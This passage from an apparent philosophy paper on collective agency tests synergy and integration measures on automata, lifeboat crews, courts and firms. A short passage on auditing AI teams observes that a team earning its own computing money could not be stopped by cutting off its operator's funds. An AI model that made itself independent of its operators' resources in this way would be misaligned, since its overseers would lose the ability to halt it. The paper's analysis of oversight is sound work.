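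Even so, synergy added almost nothing to the prediction once other features of the rules were known. The best predictor was approximate mass conservation, meaning that the number of live cells changes little from step to step. The average change was 21% of the grid for replicating rules and 34% for the others. In a model that included mass conservation, O-information and three other features, the standardised coefficient was −2.09 for mass conservation and −0.01 for O-information.

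The labels are also uncertain. When Yin ran 2,500 of the "non-replicating" rules for twice as long, 66% showed multiplying patterns too, so the comparison may partly be between rules that produce copies early and rules that produce them late.

Self-replication is different from self-maintenance. Most worker ants never reproduce, but they eat, heal and defend the nest. Conversely, a pattern can replicate perfectly without lasting. Doubrovinski analyses a rule under which each cell on a square grid becomes the XOR of its four neighbours. After four steps, any four-by-four pattern has become four exact copies of itself, with nothing left where it started. The rule does the copying, so it works equally well on a careful design or random noise. The census includes the eight-neighbour version of this rule.

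The census shows that synergy in small patches only weakly indicates that a rule allows copying. It can't show whether synergy indicates that a pattern maintains itself, though some of its other results come closer to that question. Of the 978 rules in the stricter test, 571 had patterns that still replicated after losing a cell. Yin did not count these among the strict self-replicators because their exact structure did not seem necessary, but tolerance of damage is what one would look for in self-maintenance. A further study could damage lasting patterns, record which ones repair themselves, and compare the emergence scores of the patterns themselves.

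### Flames, hurricanes and firms

If self-maintenance were enough for agency, flames and hurricanes might be agents, because each helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist, at least for a while. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and its heat draws in fresh air. A hurricane draws up warm, moist air from the sea, and this air releases the energy that drives the winds.

Barandiaran allows such systems "a rudimentary form" of self but does not call them full agents. A tornado affects its surroundings but can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert try to capture this difference with their scrambling test. If they swapped hurricanes between different warm seas, the hurricanes would last about as long as before. If they swapped food-storing birds between forests, the birds would no longer know where to find their food, and more would die. A rock also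 scores low on this test, because it lasts just as long in another field.

The hurricane's low score depends on which surroundings the test includes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert move hurricanes only to places with warm water and cool air above it. If they also moved some to dry land, many would soon die out, and the hurricanes' original location over warm sea would look like valuable information. A wildfire raises the same difficulty because moving it from the edge of a forest to burnt ground would put it out. An experimenter could separate these cases from the bird by leaving each system where it is and changing only its internal state. Erasing the bird's memory would endanger it, but a hurricane has no stored record of its surroundings to erase.

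| System | What its activity keeps up | What comes from outside | If the supply fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Melted wax and a flow of air | Wick, wax and oxygen | It goes out |
| Hurricane | A flow of warm, moist air | A warm sea | It weakens |
| Bacterium | Its membrane and chemical reactions | Food | It swims towards more |
| Firm | Its staff, equipment and funds | Customers, laws and courts | It cuts costs or finds new customers |
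| AI team with a human operator | Its plans and shared records | Computers, electricity and instructions | It stops until someone restarts it |

Firms meet this condition better than one might expect. They depend on courts to enforce their contracts and on customers for money, much as a bacterium depends on its surroundings for food. The test is whether the system regulates what it depends on. A firm replaces employees who leave, repairs its machines and changes its products when sales fall. Different departments do different parts of this work, and bankruptcy is bad for the firm in a fairly literal sense. Barandiaran counts human organisations as cases of organisational emergence and includes governments among the systems that really have powers of agency.

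AI groups are further from meeting the condition. Barandiaran notes that machines such as robots depend on people for their design and continued existence. A project description published by the John Templeton Foundation likewise contrasts computers that solve complex tasks with living agents that act on their own needs, though as a starting point for research, not a finding. An AI team may correct its plans and pass on its notes when one member fails, but that maintains its work more than the team itself. The case would be stronger if the team earned the money for its own computers, restarted members that crashed, and changed its way of working when either was at risk. An auditor could test this by withdrawing a resource and seeing whether the team, its operator or nobody made up for the loss.

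### Goals without metabolism

Functionalists can reply that agency requires goals and some ability to pursue them, but not metabolism or a similar process. On List and Pettit's definition, a group that represents the world and acts on its motivations is an agent even if a ministry pays all its bills. A person who depends on outside support can also be an agent, as when a patient kept alive by a ventilator decides to refuse treatment.

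Agents also act against their own survival. People go on hunger strike, for example. A committee may campaign for a new law and dissolve itself once parliament passes it, so its goal can hardly be a form of self-preservation.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert partly answer this by arguing that an agent acting over time nearly always has to stay in existence to achieve anything else. The committee, for example, has to last until the vote. But a functionalist can accept this and conclude that self-maintenance may be a common result of agency instead of a condition for it, since almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep going.

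The organisational reply is that a self-maintaining system need not be a metabolism. Barandiaran allows for goals that arise in perception and movement, and for agents such as governments. On this broader view, a hunger striker may be maintaining a set of commitments while harming the body. The committee kept itself going through meetings, votes and recruitment until it decided to stop. But this broader view may make the condition too easy to meet. A rumour also survives by prompting people to repeat it, and few would call it an agent. Barandiaran could exclude it because its repetitions all contribute in the same way, whereas a committee's treasurer and secretary do different jobs.

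The better argument for the organisational view comes from the problem of invented goals. McGregor and colleagues proved that every system's behaviour fits some goal, so a good fit does not show that the goal is the system's own. Self-maintenance gives a reason to prefer some goals over others. A bacterium that consistently failed to find food would die, while a clock that ran slow would stay intact. This is a good reason to attribute the goal of finding food to the bacterium itself. It doesn't rule out agency in a system with an assigned goal, such as an employee carrying out a manager's plan.

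The functionalist standard is probably more useful for an auditor worried about harm. A team of AI agents with a dangerous goal can do damage while someone else pays for its computers, so it would be reckless to ignore the team just because it could not survive alone. Self-maintenance still affects how easily people could stop the team, since cutting off the operator's money would not stop a team that earned its own. It also matters to whether anything can be good or bad for the team itself, which a goal in a prompt does not settle.

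## Whether a collective agent must score high

A high emergence score cannot show that a group is an agent, but a low score could still help rule a group out. If every collective agent had to score high, an auditor could skip groups with low scores. That would save a lot of work, since testing for a goal or for self-maintenance means interfering with the group. But if some collective agents score low, the auditor would miss them.

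### A crew in lockstep

Suppose the three members of a lifeboat crew always share one plan, which is to make for either the harbour or the beach. Both plans are equally likely at the start, and the crew then keeps to its plan. If the macro variable V is the crew's plan, it gives 1 bit about its own next value. Each member's plan also gives 1 bit, because anyone who knows one member's plan knows the crew's. So

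Ψ = 1 − (1 + 1 + 1) = −2

A crew of ten would score −9, although it is just as well coordinated. The scores are negative because the measure counts the same bit repeatedly. The correction that Sas and colleagues propose adds back 2 × 1 bits to the smaller crew's score, which brings it to exactly 0. Choosing another macro variable would not help, since one member's plan already determines the state of the whole crew. Riedl and Rosas make the general point that a system needs some differentiation among its parts to have synergy, because perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information.

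The crew could still pursue a goal. If a sandbank blocked the way to the harbour, all three might row around it together, and they might turn back for a swimmer they had missed. None of this would create any synergy between their plans.

An agent even has a good reason to store its goal redundantly. Suppose each of three crew members has an independent 10% chance of falling overboard. If everyone knows the plan, it is lost only if all three are lost, so it survives 99.9% of the time. If the plan is the parity of three bits, each known to a different member, it survives only if all three members do, which happens about 73% of the time. Riedl and Rosas describe the same trade-off, in which redundancy makes a system robust and synergy makes it efficient but fragile.

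They also expect more capable systems to shift from redundancy towards synergy, because synergy can encode more information with the same number of parts. They cite a study of language models in which disabling the most synergistic attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of a text) harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones did. This suggests that synergy is necessary for tasks that require combining information. But a group can have a goal that requires very little combining of information, such as rowing to a harbour that everyone can see. In the guessing game, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself.

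Real crews are never in perfect lockstep, and mistakes can raise the corrected score. Suppose each member adopts the majority's last plan but gets it wrong one time in ten. The majority plan then gives about 0.82 bits of information about its own next value, and each member's plan gives about 0.49. Ψ is about −0.66, and the corrected score is about 0.32. The crew that makes mistakes scores higher than the perfect one because a single member's plan predicts what the crew will do less reliably.

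### The leader's plan and the crew's plan

A crew might stay in perfect lockstep because each member remembers an instruction received on shore, because the others copy the first member, or because each member follows the majority. The record of the crew's behavior doesn't show which. Ψ is −2 and the corrected score is 0 in all three cases, but the crew responds differently in each when someone changes one member's plan.

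| What keeps the crew together | First member's plan changes | Second member's plan changes | Ψ if all plans are set at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each remembers the instruction | Only that member changes | Only that member changes | 0.43 |
| The others copy the first member | The whole crew changes | The member returns to the old plan | −0.81 |
| All follow the majority | The member returns to the old plan | The member returns to the old plan | 0.43 |

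The second crew simply carries out its leader's plan. On the functional conception, we should look for the beliefs and desires behind the crew's actions, and here they seem to be in the leader's head. The leader was an agent before joining the crew and will have other goals after leaving it, so we can explain everything the crew does without adding a second agent. This makes the leader different from a person's brain, which also directs the rest of the body, though we call the whole person the agent.

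A group's goal can outlast its leader. When a coastguard captain falls ill during a rescue, the next officer takes over and continues it because the service requires this. The goal is then more plausibly the coastguard's than either officer's. But at any moment, the crew may still be copying one person and have no synergy.

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, also distinguishes group agency from joint agency. People who carry a piano downstairs together are acting jointly, he explains, but we can make sense of what they do without attributing beliefs and desires to the group, as long as each person has suitable intentions about what they are doing together. Anyone who thinks that collective agents must have synergy could therefore say that a crew in lockstep is only acting jointly.

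That is plausible for the crew that remembers an instruction, but less so for the crew that follows the majority. If a new member arrives with a different plan, the newcomer adopts the plan the other two share. One could replace all three members one at a time, and the crew would keep its original plan. No member can change the plan alone, so it is reasonable to attribute the plan to the crew.

The last column of the table supports a better defence of the requirement. If an experimenter sets the three plans at random, the majority predicts its own next value perfectly, while each member's plan alone gives only about 0.19 bits about that value. So the crew that follows the majority has a capacity for synergy that never appears while everyone agrees. Perhaps a collective agent must have this capacity, even if its ordinary behaviour doesn't show it.

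An auditor with only activity logs could not use this version of the requirement, because three crews would get the same score from their logs. This version may also be false. The heaters that check their effect respond to interventions as a single agent would, but their present settings don't influence their next ones, so they would score zero even if someone set them at random.

### The discursive dilemma

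The best argument that collective agents need synergy comes from List and Philip Pettit's work on how groups form judgments. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
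| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) generalises it to a "discursive dilemma" for any group that professes purposes. He argues that such a group is bound to resolve the dilemma by making its judgments consistent at the level of the group. The court could do this by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows. It would then find the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree.

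List and Pettit proved that when questions are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every question alike. Letting one judge decide everything would guarantee consistency, but the judges would no longer count equally, and the court's judgments would just be that judge's.

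The judges' own verdicts also don't determine the verdict of a court that votes on premises. Suppose Judge C had answered no to both premises. The judges' verdicts would still be yes, no and no, but the majority would now deny that the defendant broke the contract, so the court would find the defendant not liable instead of liable. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude to a question has to depend on its members' attitudes to a whole set of questions. They regard this as a kind of autonomy, because the group can hold a view that few of its members hold.

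A group agent needs consistent judgments, and it can't reliably get them by polling its members on each question separately. It has to combine what different members think about different questions, so we should expect synergy, with the information about its judgment lying in the members taken together.

### The synergy in a verdict

A calculation shows how much synergy the premise-based rule produces. Suppose all six votes on the premises are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The court accepts each premise half of the time, so it finds the defendant liable a quarter of the time, and the uncertainty of the verdict is about 0.81 bits. If a judge accepts both premises, the chance of liability rises to 9/16. If the judge accepts only one, it is 3/16, and if neither, 1/16. On average, one judge's pair of votes gives about 0.13 bits about the verdict:

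0.81 − 3 × 0.13 ≈ 0.42

So at least 0.42 bits of the verdict's information are synergy. The argument identifies a real property, but other ways of deciding also produce synergy.

| How the three judges decide | Uncertainty of the verdict | Total from single judges | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two premises | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Vote directly on liability | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Vote on one unrelated yes/no question | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
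| One judge decides both premises | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Vote on the two premises, but always agree | 0.81 | 2.43 | −1.62 |

An ordinary majority vote on a single question leaves slightly more synergy than the premise-based rule does. Yet the vote lacks the feature that List and Pettit's argument for group autonomy depends on, because the group's judgment is a simple function of its members' judgments on the same question. Synergy therefore doesn't distinguish groups with this kind of autonomy from groups without it.

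The last row is a problem for the claim that collective agents must score high. The judges follow the same rule as in the first row, but because they always agree, the remainder falls to −1.62. Correcting for repeated counting raises it to zero. Yet the court has the same procedure for reaching consistent judgments as in the first row, and would use it if the judges disagreed. Even when the judges vote independently, the premise-based verdict differs from the majority of their own verdicts in only 6 of the 64 possible combinations, about 9%, so a court could sit for a long time before its verdict had to depart from the majority's.

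These figures describe a verdict and the votes behind it, but Ψ depends on how the present relates to the future. If every case is new and the votes are independent from one case to the next, today's verdict gives no information about tomorrow's, and Ψ is zero. If the judges vote on the same case every day and never change their minds, Ψ is 0.42. A court that keeps repeating one decision would therefore score higher than a court that decides new cases.

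The synergy in the first row also does not require judges. A counting machine that read six random ballots and applied the same rule would also leave 0.42 bits. Its answers would even be consistent, but they would serve no purpose of the machine's own. A court, by contrast, orders the defendant to pay, treats the contract as valid in later disputes and may reopen a case when new evidence appears. On List's functional definition, an agent's representations must guide its actions in pursuit of what it wants, so a group agent's autonomy requires more than synergy between votes.

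Some critics doubt that List and Pettit's argument establishes even a group's autonomy. List and Pettit concluded that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that one can't predict a group's attitudes from its members'. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that neither conclusion follows from the fact that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, or that its beliefs must often depend on members' views about other propositions. The court's verdict, for example, depends on votes about other questions, but anyone who knows all six votes and the rule can predict it with certainty.

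Another objection is that members may vote strategically. Judge B thinks that the contract was valid but that the defendant should not pay. Judge B could change the court's verdict to "not liable" by voting that the contract was invalid. Someone who treated that verdict as the result of the court's own reasoning would miss the best explanation, which is that one judge misreported a belief to get a result. A score based on the votes would not reflect this either, since the votes don't show what the judges believe.

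### Group agents with little integration

Although List's 2015 paper is about consciousness, it also argues more directly that a group agent can score low. It asks how firms, courts and states, which List accepts as agents, would score on Φ, integrated information theory's measure of integration. In the simplified version List uses, one splits a system into two sets of parts, A and B, sets B's state at random and measures how much uncertainty this causes in A's next state. One then does the same in the other direction and adds the two results. After repeating this for each possible split, one divides each sum by the size of the smaller set. The split with the lowest result is the system's weakest, and Φ is the sum for that split before the division.

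For example, suppose a firm has two departments of 50 people whose only contact is a yes/no message in each direction at each step. Randomising one department can add at most 1 bit of uncertainty to the other, so Φ is at most 1 + 1 = 2 bits for the whole 100-person firm. The firm could still pursue its aims very effectively, since dividing work between fairly separate departments is often a good way to organise it.

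List gives three reasons to expect low values in real organisations:

- Large organisations usually consist of units that depend more on their own members than on one another.
- A board or assembly could keep working reasonably well even if something random replaced some of its members, because the others would adjust.
- Individual members do much of the information processing themselves, and the connections between them add comparatively little.

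List offers these as heuristic reasons and does not calculate Φ for any organisation. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the United States is highly integrated, but List replies that Schwitzgebel means integration in a looser, functional sense. List seems right that a group agent doesn't need a high Φ, because the functional definition of an agent doesn't require its parts to be hard to separate.

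However, a low Φ does not always mean low synergy. In the version of Φ that Albantakis and colleagues use, a system scores zero if information flows through it in only one direction. Three judges who send their votes to a clerk and never hear back would therefore have a Φ of zero, even though their votes have at least 0.42 bits of synergy about the verdict. Anyone who claims that collective agents must score high therefore needs to specify which score they mean.

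### A different necessary condition

Kagan and colleagues propose a necessary condition for agency that does not compare a whole with its parts. They ask how a system transforms the information it receives, and distinguish three classes:

- A Class I system has no memory. It may scale its input up or down, but one could recover the input from the output, apart from noise.
- A Class II system changes its input in a way that one can't simply reverse, and it may remember past inputs, but the rule for the change stays the same.
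- A Class III system changes its own rule as a result of what it has done.

If I is the input, R the response and T the rule, a simple Class III system follows two equations, apart from noise:

R now = T now (I now)

T next = G(T now, R now)

G describes how the system's latest response alters its rule. In a Class II system, T never changes, so there is no second equation.

The argument for requiring Class III is that a test for agency has to look at the mechanism, because behaviour can mislead, as when the best poker player is dealt bad cards and loses. Kagan and colleagues hold that a system that only applies a fixed rule is reacting, however complicated the rule. Their possible example of Class II processing is people with damage to the visual cortex who respond to objects they can't consciously see. These patients report no sense of agency over their responses. But the lack of a sense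 of agency is weak evidence that agency is missing, especially in a theory meant to cover firms and machines.

They illustrate the classes with simulations of a thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. They fed each device a smoothly alternating signal and plotted its output against its input. The thermostat's points lay on two fixed lines, which indicates no memory. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly because its response depended on recent inputs under a fixed rule. The other memristor also adjusted its own sensitivity, and its loop gradually shifted. When they sped the signal up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, this memristor's sensitivity rose, while the ordinary one's soon settled at a constant level.

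The condition is easy to meet, since one adaptive electrical component is enough. Kagan and colleagues accept this, because they claim only that Class III processing is necessary for agency, not sufficient. But the boundary between the classes is less clear than the equations make it look. The adaptive memristor changes its sensitivity according to a fixed law, so if we count sensitivity as part of its memory, the memristor follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Kagan and colleagues object to making agency depend on an observer's frame, but their test depends on which variables the observer treats as the rule and which as the memory.

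A system can easily meet their condition without a high emergence score, or have a high score without meeting the condition. The single memristor can belong to Class III, though it has no separate parts for Ψ to compare it with. The three bits that keep their parity have a Ψ of 1 but fail the condition, because they receive no input and never change their rule. A crew in lockstep that learned from each rescue and always changed its methods together could be in Class III without any synergy.

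Another problem is that the condition doesn't rule out any group of people. Kagan and colleagues assign a system to the highest class of processing it contains, and people learn, so any group of people would be in Class III, including the crowd running from the rain. The condition could rule out a group only if one applied it to the group's own procedures and left aside what the members learn individually.

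The court and the counting machine both apply a fixed rule to six votes, and the verdict alone doesn't reveal the votes, so as voting procedures they are both in Class II. But suppose the court has a standing procedure for reviewing its rule and, after several verdicts it comes to regard as mistakes, starts to require unanimity on each premise. Its past decisions have then changed how it makes new ones, which puts the court itself in Class III. With independent votes, the court would find a defendant liable in only 1 case in 64 under the new rule. The verdict would have 0.12 bits of uncertainty, so its synergy could be at most that, compared with at least 0.42 bits under the old rule.
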